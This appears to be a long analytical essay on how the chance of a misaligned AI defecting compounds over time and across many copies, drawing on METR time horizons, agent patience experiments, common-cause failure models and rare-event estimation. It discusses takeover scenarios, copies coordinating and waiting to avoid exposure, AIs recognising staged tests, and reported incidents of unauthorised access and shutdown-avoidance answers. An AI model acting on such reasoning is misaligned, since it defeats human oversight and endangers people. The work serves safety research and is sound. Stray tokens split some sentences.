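Nobody has observed a catastrophic defection, so there is no data on how its rate changes over time. The nearest evidence concerns two much less serious events, neither of which is defection. AI agents, which are models that work through a task on their own, sometimes fail at software tasks, and they sometimes take a small reward when they could have waited for a larger one. Researchers have struggled to establish whether the rates of these events fall, even though they can count thousands of each.

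### A half-life for AI agents

METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then works out how an agent's success rate falls as tasks take the professionals longer. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which it succeeds half the time.

In 2025, Ord modelled these tasks with a constant hazard rate per minute of human working time, which explains much of this decline. One reason to expect a constant rate is that a long task is a chain of shorter ones, and an agent that cannot recover from mistakes fails if it gets any of them wrong. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of all two-hour tasks. Under this model, an agent's 80% horizon should also be 32% as long as its 50% horizon.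 METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

The model fit people less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would predict about 6% success on twelve-hour tasks, but they managed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their earlier mistakes, or that the figures might combine people of different ability.

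METR (2026) stresses that a time horizon is not the length of time an agent can work independently, and that agents usually finish tasks much faster than people. An agent's half-life therefore does not give a failure rate per year, even for ordinary mistakes.

### The Weibull curve

Ord soon changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a reanalysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton, who replaced the constant rate with a Weibull curve. On this curve, the chance of getting through time t without failing is

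S = e^(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the timescale and k, the shape parameter, determines how the hazard rate changes. If k is 1, the rate is constant. If k is below 1 the rate falls over time, and if k is above 1 it rises, as the human death rate does in old age. With k = 0.6, each doubling of the time lowers the hazard rate by about a quarter.

If defection followed such a curve, the curve's shape would matter a great deal. The table gives three illustrative AIs, each with a cumulative hazard of 0.01 in its first year.

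| Shape parameter k | Chance of defection within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (falling rate) | 3.9% | 9.9% | 15% |
| 1 (constant rate) | 9.5% | 39% | 63% |
| 1.5 (rising rate) | 27% | 97% | over 99.9% |

Even in the top row defection is certain eventually, because the rate falls only in proportion to 1/t^0.4 and its total is infinite.

Hamilton's estimates of k were between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord was persuaded because every model had a k significantly below 1. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler curve it extends. The estimates had hardly changed as models improved over the years. Better models failed less often at every stage of a task, but their failure rates did not seem to fall more steeply as the task went on.

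Ord still had doubts, because METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve. The two curves also give very different estimates for rare failures. The length of task that an agent completes 99% of the time (its 99% horizon) is one twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's, and there is not enough data to tell which is right. METR thinks that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty. Its 2026 set had 228 tasks in total.

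### Falling rates or different tasks

Another possible explanation for Hamilton's result is that some tasks are harder than others per minute of human time. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. As with the death rates discussed earlier, a group's average rate can fall even though no member's rate does.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a constant 1% chance of failure per minute, and half are hard, with a constant 10% chance.

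| Human time for the task | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Apparent failure rate per minute since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 90% | 35% | 63% | 4.7% |
| 20 minutes | 82% | 12% | 47% | 2.9% |
| 40 minutes | 67% | 1.5% | 34% | 1.6% |
| 80 minutes | 45% | 0.02% | 22% | 1.1% |

As a task goes on, hard tasks almost stop contributing successes, so easy ones increasingly determine how the average success rate declines. The averages alone therefore make the agent's failure rate appear to drop by about three quarters.

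Ruiqi Zhao generalizes this possibility in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Zhao assumes that all tasks share one shape parameter, but that each task's difficulty multiplies its failure rate by a factor that can vary across tasks in any way. If the pooled results then follow a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6, the shape within each task could be 0.6 or any higher number. When Zhao simulated tasks whose failure rates stayed constant over time but whose difficulty varied widely, a Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53. Hamilton's estimates are therefore lower limits for the shape within tasks, and more data of the same kind would not change that.

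METR's tasks seem to vary widely in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but less than a minute across all tasks of a given length, because the hard ones greatly lower the average success rate. A statistician who works with METR replied that part of this spread probably comes from tasks for which METR had only estimated the human time.

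Clearer evidence comes from giving an agent the same task several times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculate that about 60% of these sets of runs would be all successes or all failures if the runs were independent and only the length of a task mattered. In METR's data, 83% are. Some tasks are evidently much easier for agents than others of the same length.

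### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs can also help separate the two explanations. In the example above, suppose the agent attempts every 20-minute task twice. It succeeds both times on 67% of the easy tasks and 1.5% of the hard ones, an average of 34%. This equals its success rate on 40-minute tasks, because with constant failure rates two 20-minute attempts are as risky as one 40-minute attempt.

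If all tasks were equally hard and the failure rate fell within each task, the average success rates could be the same, but the agent would succeed on both of two attempts at only 22% (0.47 × 0.47) of the 20-minute tasks. It would also be less likely to fail in the last 20 minutes of a long task than in the first 20 minutes of a new one. If the rate instead rose within each task, the agent would succeed on both attempts at more than 34% of the 20-minute tasks.

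Zhao applied this comparison to METR's data and found no evidence that failure rates fall within tasks. In the older of two datasets, the rates seemed to rise for all five leading models. In the newer one, they seemed to rise for nine of the ten leading models, but for none when Zhao excluded tasks whose human completion times were estimated.

All of this depends on what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, which is that the first 20 minutes of a 40-minute task are as hard as a 20-minute task. Software projects may well violate it, because a longer project might begin with more code to read, making even its first steps harder. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian find that METR's tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AIs. Researchers usually cannot detect a violation of the prefix assumption if they record only whether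 an agent completed each task. They need to record whether it was still on course at some fixed point during the task.

### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao tested the assumption in four preregistered experiments, meaning the main analyses were fixed before the results came in. The model did chains of simple arithmetic. It received a starting number and two lists of numbers, and at each step it had to multiply its latest result by the next number in one list and then add the next number in the other. The first 24 steps of a 48-step chain were identical to a complete 24-step chain. In each experiment, Zhao ran the model eight times on each of 100 chains at each length.

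In all four experiments, models did worse on the same opening steps when the chain was longer, which contradicts the prefix assumption. In the first, the open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 arithmetic steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain continued to 48, a gap of 15.5 percentage points. The same model showed gaps of 9.5 to 14 points in the next two experiments. In the fourth, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did 31.5 points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain had 96.

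Most of the gap for Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists in the prompt. Lengthening the lists while still asking for only 24 results lowered its performance by 11.5 points. For gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half of the gap. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and set the remaining 24 steps as a new task, its error rate fell back to the low level seen on a short chain.

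Zhao also compared the two halves of the longer chains. In every experiment, the risk of failure built up faster in the second half for at least some chains. This finding does not depend on the prefix assumption, because it compares different stages of the same runs.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) also found that models' error rates rose as a task went on. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Part of the cause was the models' own earlier mistakes. When the researchers planted errors in the record of previous turns, models made more errors later, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reasoned at length before answering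 largely avoided this effect.

Both tasks are narrow. Zhao used two open models and one kind of arithmetic, and neither task resembles the work of a software agent, let alone a decision to defect. Still, they give a reason to doubt that a rate measured over a short period applies to the start of a longer one. An AI may behave differently in the first year of a job it expects to last fifty years than in a job it expects to last only one. For a patient AI, the difference might even be the opposite of the one in Zhao's experiments, since an AI with longer to wait has less reason to defect early.

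### An experiment in waiting

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) tests patience more directly. It adapts the Stanford marshmallow test, in which young children could eat one treat immediately or wait and receive two. At each of 20 steps, an AI agent could eat its marshmallow or wait. Eating earned one point and ended the run, while waiting through all 20 steps earned two points. The researchers ran this test 84,540 times with models from eight families.

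They also gave some agents a persona, such as a child, an older person or somebody who craves marshmallows. They let some agents see what others were doing, and made some question themselves with a special tool before deciding.

The agent ate the marshmallow at the first step in 6.2% of runs, and by the end it had eaten it in 17.6%. Over the last 19 steps, an average of only about 0.7% of the remaining agents gave in at each step. Extrapolating the first step's rate to all 20 steps would have predicted failure in 72% of runs.

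The agents' stated reasons also changed. Among those that gave in during the first six steps, 42.6% cited impulse or craving, compared with 16.0% of those that gave in during the last six. In the later group, 42.4% weighed costs against benefits and 19.7% mentioned fatigue or boredom. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models had most likely learned how people talk about self-control, since nothing in a language model gets tired over 20 steps. They do not treat the explanations as evidence of what went on inside the models. The mix of agents may also have contributed to the change, because those with a child persona mostly cited impulse and were among the most likely to give in.

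The researchers had deliberately mixed patient and impatient agents, so the failure rate could fall as the impatient ones gave in, even if no agent became more patient by resisting. At any given step, the odds of giving in were more than eight times as high for a child persona as for an adult one. When the researchers removed the personas, the burst of early failures largely disappeared and almost every agent waited to the end.

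Such a mixture can come close to reproducing the results. If 12% of agents had a 50% chance of giving in at every step, and the other 88% had a 0.3% chance, about 6% would give in at the first step and 17% by the end, which is close to the real figures. In this example, the failure rate falls because the impatient agents drop out, even though no agent becomes more patient.

Individual models also behaved differently from the pooled figures. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low and nearly level failure rate throughout. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mainly in the first few steps. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small peaked early and again in the last six steps, when the larger reward was closest. Stopping the experiment halfway would have missed this second peak. The loss of impatient agents can lower an average rate but cannot raise it, so some of these agents must have become more likely to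 give in as the end approached.

The experiment is weak evidence about how long a misaligned AI would wait. Most of the models were small, and all are well behind the leading ones of late 2026. The reward was a pretend marshmallow, and many of the failures came from agents assigned to play an impatient character. The agents also knew exactly when the larger reward would arrive, whereas an AI waiting to defect might not know whether its opportunity would ever come. The results do show that a model may fail to wait even when waiting is plainly the better choice. Requiring agents to question themselves slightly increased the odds of giving in at each step.

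For the compounding argument, the main lesson is that a failure rate can fall without any individual AI becoming safer. If people ran many different AIs for twenty years and retired each one that committed a serious offence, the yearly number of offences per AI would probably fall because the AIs most prone to offend would tend to be retired first. Bogdanov and colleagues could check for this effect by removing the personas and rerunning the experiment, but people with a fleet of AIs in service would not know which ones were impatient until those AIs had acted.

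## How the number of copies changes the risk

Once a company has trained an AI model, it can run as many copies as it has computers for. If each copy has a small chance of defecting, and something different would set off each one, a million copies are roughly a million times as dangerous as one. The risk doesn't scale this way if the same event would set off all of them.

Suppose each copy has a hazard rate of 1 in 100 million per year that it runs. A single copy running for fifty years then has a 1 in 2 million chance of defecting. If a million copies run at the same time and their triggers are independent, their rates add up to 0.01 a year. The chance that at least one defects is then about 1% in any one year and 39% over fifty years.

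Now suppose that only one kind of event could make a copy defect, that it would make all of them defect, and that it has a 1 in 100 million chance of happening each year. The chance of defection over fifty years is then 1 in 2 million, whether the company runs one copy or a million.

Over fifty years, a million copies produce 0.5 defections on average, whether they have independent triggers and defect one at a time or share a trigger that has a 1 in 2 million chance of making them all defect. If it isn't known how the copies depend on one another, the yearly chance of at least one defection could be anywhere from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100.

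### What copies can share

Copies may share the disposition, the trigger or the decision to act, and they can share one of these without sharing the others.

Exact copies of a model have the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so either all of them have the disposition or none do. If there is a 25% chance that the model has it, the chance that at least one copy ever defects is at most 25%, even with a billion copies. If each copy instead had an independent 25% chance, about a quarter would have the disposition, and with enough copies a defection would be almost certain.

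Companies often fine-tune a model for different jobs by training it a little further on specialised data. A commenter on *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, a post by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, expected fine-tuning to make a significant difference to how well aligned each version is. Hubinger replied that once a model is general enough to do every task, fine-tuning only directs it to the right one and probably doesn't change its alignment. If so, a million specialised versions are no more independent in their alignment than a million exact copies.

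Copies with the same disposition can encounter different triggers. An odd request from a customer reaches one copy, while news of a war may reach them all. Copies that encounter the same trigger may also decide differently, because their output is partly random and they have seen different inputs.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often two AI agents fail together, though on ordinary tasks. In the 18,000 runs of its main experiment, one agent handed its work to another. When both agents were instances of the same model, both failed in 90% of the runs in which either did. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the link between their failures, but choosing one from a different company did not detectably weaken it further.

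If two such agents each failed 5% of the time, both would fail in 0.25% of runs if their failures were independent, but in about 4.7% if their failures overlapped by 90%. This matters for oversight because, as Bhardwaj and colleagues point out, an agent that reviews another's work is very often the same model with a different prompt. The result is less informative about copies doing unrelated jobs, because both agents in a run worked on the same task and so shared a trigger by design.

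### Splitting the rate into separate and shared parts

Nuclear engineers have a similar problem with backup equipment. A plant may have several emergency pumps in case one breaks down, but a flood or a design fault could disable them all. Engineers call such an event a common cause. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) describes the simplest way to calculate its effect, the beta-factor model. In this model, a fixed fraction β of each component's failure rate comes from common causes, which disable every component, and the rest comes from causes that affect only that component.

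For N copies of an AI, each with hazard rate λ, this gives

rate of separate defections = N(1 − β)λ

rate of all copies defecting at once = βλ.

Only the separate part of the risk grows with the number of copies. The table uses the same illustrative figures as before, a million copies and a 1 in 100 million chance per instance-year.

| Shared fraction β | Chance of any defection within 50 years | Chance that all copies defect at once within 50 years |
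|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39% | none |
| 10% | 36% | 1 in 20 million |
| 90% | 4.9% | 1 in 2.2 million |
| 99% | 0.5% | 1 in 2 million |
| 100% | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2 million |

Even if 99% of each copy's defection rate is shared, the remaining 1% makes at least one defection 10,000 times as likely as with one copy.

The last column looks reassuring only because the example fixes each copy's total rate at 1 in 100 million, and the shared part cannot exceed the total. Suppose instead that this figure covers only the separate triggers, and that an unnoticed shared trigger adds a rate of 0.1% a year. The chance that all the copies defect at once within fifty years is then 4.9%. A million instance-years without a defection would be little evidence against such a trigger if all the copies had run during the same twelve months.

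The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns that the beta-factor model overstates the risk for groups of more than three or four components, because real common causes often leave some of them working. One alternative it describes includes lethal shocks, which disable every component, and nonlethal shocks, which give each component the same independent chance of failing. The original version had only nonlethal shocks and underestimated how often many components would fail together, so engineers added lethal ones.

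For AI copies, a nonlethal shock might be an event that all of them learn about but very few act on. Suppose such a shock occurs once a century on average and gives each copy a 1 in a million chance of defecting. Each copy's rate is again 1 in 100 million a year. With a million copies, 63% of shocks cause at least one defection, so the yearly rate of such shocks is 0.63%. With 100 million copies, practically every shock causes defections, typically about a hundred at once, but the yearly rate cannot exceed 1% because shocks occur only once a century on average. If the triggers were independent, 100 million copies would have a 63% chance of at least one defection each year.

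Plants can limit some common causes of failure by staggering maintenance, so that they can find a mistake on one pump before a technician repeats it on the next. Developers can likewise send a software update to a few copies first. But this helps only if problems appear quickly, and an AI that is waiting to defect might give no sign of it. Wyman and Johnson, in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, a paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, note that hardware failures with a common cause are often spread out in time, which has helped plants cope with them. Identical software in identical systems can fail everywhere at the same moment, and AI copies are more like software than hardware in this respect.

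### Sotos's model of many independent actors

The closest formal precedent for the independent case is about people. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, asks how long a civilization can last once many individuals are able to end it, for instance with an engineered virus. In the model, E entities each have a chance P per year of using such a weapon. They act independently, and the first to act ends the civilization. The chance of surviving y years is

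(1 − P)^(Ey),

and the median survival time is about 0.7/(EP). Sotos counted roughly 180,000 people who had published at least five papers involving genetic techniques in eight years, as a rough guide to how large E could become. Machine intelligences could count towards E too. For the million AI copies above, EP is 0.01 and the median time to the first defection is about 70 years.

Sotos calculates that if E grows by 1% a year, a median time of 600 years falls to about 190. The number of AI copies could grow much faster. If it doubled every year, the median of 70 years would fall to less than six.

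One limit of the analogy is that Sotos's entities have motives of their own, whereas copies of a model may share one disposition. This changes the effect of uncertainty. Sotos argues that survival would be shorter if P varied around the same average, since a single entity that was certain to act would end civilization at once. That is true if the entities differ from one another. But if all copies have the same unknown rate, a defection is less likely than if that rate were known to equal its average, as is also true for a single AI.

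A more serious difference is that in Sotos's model the first attempt always succeeds and near misses affect no one. A lone AI copy that defected would face human operators and other AIs, and might well fail.

### Lone attempts and simultaneous ones

Suppose one in a thousand attempts by a single copy leads to a catastrophe. With a million copies and independent triggers, the chance of catastrophe over fifty years is then about 0.05%, far below the 39% chance that at least one copy defects. But it is still a thousand times the 1 in 2 million chance that a shared trigger would set off every copy. Independent triggers can therefore be more dangerous than a shared one, even though each attempt is weaker, because an attempt is much more likely.

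The comparison reverses if several copies must defect together to succeed. The chance that three of the million copies independently defect within the same week at some point in fifty years is about 1 in 100 million. A shared trigger is more likely to make three defect together, even if it accounts for only a tenth of each copy's defection rate.

In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano says he thinks joint action by AIs is the more likely route to catastrophe. He imagines a world in which AIs run factories and data centres, write most code, and do most of the monitoring of other AIs. A single misbehaving AI is generally not a problem there, because the others oppose it or alert people, and each AI behaves well because it knows this. But if the AIs could take over together, it would make sense for each to join in if and only if it expected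 the others to. As in a revolt, there are two stable outcomes, one in which no AI acts because each expects to be crushed, and one in which they all act because each expects the others to join.

Christiano suggests several things that could tip the world from one outcome to the other. A war might make it harder for people to notice and correct problems, a few early defections might convince other AIs that people were losing control, or the models might tell one another that it was time to defect. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a similar cascade, which would probably start during a conflict, natural disaster or serious cyberattack. A few automated systems go wrong, their failures add to the disturbance, and more systems fail because conditions no longer resemble those of their training. People might be unable to recover from the combined failures, even though not all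 of them would be defections.

In a cascade, one copy's defection triggers defections by other copies. Let r be the average number of further copies that each defection sets off directly. If r is 0.5, a first defection leads to an average of two defections in total, including itself, and if r is 0.9, to ten. If r is above 1, the cascade can spread to a large share of the copies. In a simple model of random spread with r at 1.5, each first defection has a 58% chance of spreading this far. If a first defection has a 1% chance of occurring each year, as with the million independent copies, the chance of a mass defection within fifty years is 25%.

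Nobody knows what r would be, and it might be near zero in calm times and well above 1 in a war. But the example shows how the number of copies could matter most. A cascade could start with any of a million copies, because each can be triggered separately, and it could spread because they all share the same disposition.

### Whether every copy can stay patient

If a takeover needs many copies of the AI, all of them have to hold back until the right moment. A copy that acts early and fails could expose the disposition they share. This suggests that it becomes harder for them all to keep waiting as the number of copies grows.

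*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses a problem with the same structure. Several agents share a goal, any of them could take some step alone, and each judges the value of that step with an independent error. If each agent has a probability p of wrongly thinking that a harmful step is worthwhile, the chance that at least one of N agents takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In one of the paper's examples, p is about 16%, and the chance is about 50% with four agents. With a million agents, the chance is 63% even if p is only 1 in a million.

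A misaligned copy that tries to defect too early could protect people by exposing the disposition it shares with the other copies. Suppose that with one million copies, lone attempts occur at a rate of 1% a year. Half of them fail in plain view and lead developers to remove the disposition from every copy, and one in a thousand causes a catastrophe. Suppose also that a shared trigger, which would certainly cause a catastrophe, occurs at a rate of 0.1% a year. The total rate of catastrophe is then 0.101% a year and the rate of exposure is 0.5%, so the chance that catastrophe comes first is 0.101/0.601, or 17%. With ten million copies, exposure comes ten times as fast but the shared trigger is no more frequent, so the chance falls to 2%, and in this example running more copies makes people safer.

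The copies might avoid the mistake, though. Bostrom and colleagues show that rational agents can escape the curse without communicating if they require stronger evidence when there are more of them. In an example where the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each of two agents should act only if it estimates the step's value at more than 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate exceeds 1. Copies of one model are well placed to do this, since each has good reason to expect the others to reason as it does. In the earlier illustration where estimates of success followed a bell curve, raising the action threshold by about 2.6 standard deviations would cancel out a millionfold increase in copies. If the odds followed a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, the copies would have to require odds a million times better, and there might be no real opportunity that good.

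A higher threshold for defecting does not reduce the risk from triggers the AI does not foresee, such as long reflection, and a million copies have a million times as many chances to encounter them. A reader of Hubinger's post pointed out that identical copies do not necessarily want the same outcome. If each copy cares about its own reward, it may have little reason to wait for the sake of the others. *Preparing for a warning shot* notes that a copy might also act too early if it expects retraining or overestimates its abilities.

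Hubinger nevertheless thinks an early warning is unlikely, because deceptive copies with similar aims could coordinate and all wait for the best moment. One reader objected that this requires a sudden jump in ability, from barely deceiving anyone to carrying out a joint takeover. Another answered that no jump is needed if AIs learn to judge their chances before they become able to win, because they would wait until they were likely to succeed. The first reader replied that smaller deceptions should still come first, such as tricking a chief executive into handing over the company's money. That seems right for AIs that want something they can get by theft, but an AI willing to wait for a takeover would have reason to avoid lesser offences that might expose it.

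People might also fail to act on a warning. Readers of Hubinger's post disagreed about how serious a warning would have to be. One thought it would take a death or the loss of millions of dollars to get people to act, while another thought a problem caught in training could be enough to persuade experts. Christiano doubts that people would give up on language models even if one threatened to murder a user's family. In the example with a million copies, if people dismissed nine in ten visible failures, the chance of catastrophe before an effective response would rise from 17% to 67%.

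Some responses to an exposed copy could make the others more patient. Christiano worries that if developers punish each small failure in training, AIs may learn to misbehave only when the misbehaviour is big enough to succeed. In *What failure looks like*, he adds that people who are good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one before one they cannot recover from. Exposing one copy protects people only if developers then remove the disposition from the others, but copies that have just learned to wait could look exactly like copies without it.

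## Estimating rates too small to observe

If a defection rate is so low that it matters only across millions of copies, testers can't measure it by watching a few copies and counting defections. They have to work out which rates they can rule out after seeing no defections, or estimate the rate from something more common than defection.

### What a clean record rules out

If each of n independent trials has a probability p of going wrong, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n, which is very nearly e^(−pn) when p is small. By convention, the 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives pn = 2.996, so

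95% upper limit ≈ 3/n.

If an AI never defects in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its defection rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a defection, the limit is 0.3%, though the true rate may be far lower or even zero. If the AI defects in one trial, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

The rule also works with instance-years in place of trials, where an instance-year is one copy running for one year. If a million copies of an AI run for three years without a defection, they complete 3 million instance-years, and the upper limit is one defection per million instance-years. At that limit, a fleet of ten million copies would average ten defections a year. The three years without a defection rule out a rate as high as one per 10,000 instance-years, but they are consistent both with an AI that never defects and with one that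 would defect almost every month in the larger fleet.

How much a clean record is worth depends on its length compared with the use ahead, with both measured in instance-years.

| Clean record compared with the use ahead | Expected defections at the upper limit | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Equally long | 3 | 95% |
| 10 times as long | 0.3 | 26% |
| 100 times as long | 0.03 | 3% |
| 300 times as long | 0.01 | 1% |

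A million copies in service for fifty years would accumulate 50 million instance-years. Testers would need to observe 15 billion instance-years without a defection to bring the upper limit on the chance of any defection during those fifty years down to 1%. That much testing would take a million copies 15,000 years.

For the same reason, engineers cannot show very high reliability by testing alone. In the aircraft example discussed earlier, a thousand test flights without a catastrophic failure would leave an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate per flight, equivalent to 300,000 failures in 100 million flights. Regulators rely on inspecting the software for the assurance that testing cannot provide.

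The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that every failure is noticed. If all the copies share a trigger, three years without a failure count as only three years of observation, no matter how many copies were running, and the upper limit on the rate is one event a year. If monitors catch only half of all defections, every upper limit doubles.

### What counts as a trial

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed cases. Even 1,000 tests of a model without sabotage would only put an upper limit of 0.3% per task on its sabotage rate, and a company's assistants may do far more than 1,000 tasks a day. The limit would also apply only to tasks like those tested.

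Anthropic's searches for serious incidents illustrate how much the choice of trials can matter. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 141,000 test transcripts in which Anthropic believed its Claude models could have reached the internet. The scan found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. Anthropic later found a fourth in transcripts the scan had missed, then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious.

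The rate was about one incident per 47,000 transcripts in the first scan and one per 120 million in the wider search. The second figure is a poor basis for a forecast, because about 98% of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access. If Anthropic gave its models internet access more often, the rate per transcript could rise sharply without any change in the models. None of the four incidents was defection in the sense used here, since the models were doing hacking exercises and had been told they were in a simulation. But a defection rate per instance-year has the same weakness if few of those years contain a real opportunity to defect.

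### Forecasting the worst query

Testers can learn more from clean trials if they know how likely each one was to go wrong. Because its output is partly random, a language model might answer the same query harmlessly 9,999 times and harmfully once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. They measure it by sampling many answers to each query or, with less computation, by calculating how likely the model is to produce one particular harmful sentence.

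They then use the worst queries in a small test to forecast the worst one in a much larger number. Let p_n be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly what to expect from the worst of n queries. Drawing on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, Jones and colleagues assume that for large n

−ln p_n = C/n^d.

C and d are estimated from the ten worst queries in the test. On the fitted curve, −ln p_n shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

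Suppose the curve gives a probability of one in a million for the worst of 100 queries and one in 10,000 for the worst of 1,000. −ln p_n has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again for each further tenfold increase in queries gives 6.1 for 10,000 queries, a probability of 0.2%, and 4.1 for 100,000 queries, a probability of 1.7%. So a developer whose worst query out of 1,000 in testing had a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer should expect the worst of 100,000 queries to have a chance of about 1 in 60.

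The main experiments used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers tested 100 to 1,000 queries and used the results to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The average error across all forecasts was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the average query.

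Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of many queries gets a harmful answer. This chance could be high even if each query was unlikely to produce harm, just as small yearly chances of defection can add up to a large one over time.

A second set of experiments tested behavior closer to defection. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer uses to set up a model as, say, a sales or medical assistant. They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, such as whether it would resist or accept a temporary shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The errors rose to 14 and 18 points, respectively, on questions where no system prompt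 in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one.

The researchers also forecast how many system prompts would make the model prefer the misaligned answer, using tests in which none had. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, which is a good result for an event absent from the tests. The simpler method was off by a factor of more than 10,000. But as Jones and colleagues note, a model's multiple-choice answers might not reflect what it does on more open-ended tasks.

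### Measuring very small probabilities

In most of these experiments the harmful answer was one fixed sentence, though a model could give the same information in many other ways. Counting harmful answers in any wording takes a very large number of samples when such answers are rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, April 2026) reduces that number by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model.

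The researchers create an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activity as it writes, which makes harmful answers more common. A second model judges whether each answer is harmful. The researchers then weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of giving it, divided by the unsafe version's probability. Suppose half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them. The original model's chance of a harmful answer is then 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000.

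This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of around 0.01%. If 500 ordinary samples included no harmful answers, they would show only that the probability was likely below 0.6%.

Such small probabilities are common. When Angell and colleagues sampled one answer to each of 313 harmful requests, the open model Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Small changes in wording also affected the chance of a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance for another open model, Phi-4, rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst of 25 rewordings. Yet estimates from 30% of the reworded requests were enough to predict the worst cases among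 the other 70%.

The experiments used fairly small models that answered single questions without reasoning at length first. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend the method to long conversations by multiplying the weights for each turn. Over a plan with thousands of steps, though, a handful of samples would probably dominate the estimate and make it unreliable. The method also requires access to the model's parameters and a judge that recognises harm, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could hide harmful behaviour from the judge.

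### When the test lacks the trigger

Both methods can measure the risk that chance variation in output leads to a bad action if the tests resemble real use. Jones and colleagues state this assumption. They study the effect of more queries of the same kind and leave changes in the kind of query to later work.

Like the coding assistant discussed earlier, a patient AI may be waiting for a clue that no test contains. Suppose the clue appears in one real task in 100,000. A sample of 1,000 real tasks has a 1% chance of including the clue, while a million tasks in deployment would include it about ten times. If the sample misses the clue, all 1,000 elicitation probabilities could be practically zero, and a curve fitted to the ten highest would not reveal the risk. Importance sampling would not help either, since it would correctly estimate a tiny risk for each of those tasks.

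Testers can stage an opportunity to defect, but the AI may recognise it as staged. If it recognises a fraction r of n tests and behaves well in those, only n(1 − r) tests count, and the upper limit on the defection rate becomes 3/(n(1 − r)). After 10,000 clean tests, the limit would be 0.03% if the AI recognised none of them, but 3% if it recognised 99%. Testers do not know r, and a patient AI would have reason to hide it.

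Agents can learn a lot about who is testing them. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which a sandboxed agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite initial countermeasures.

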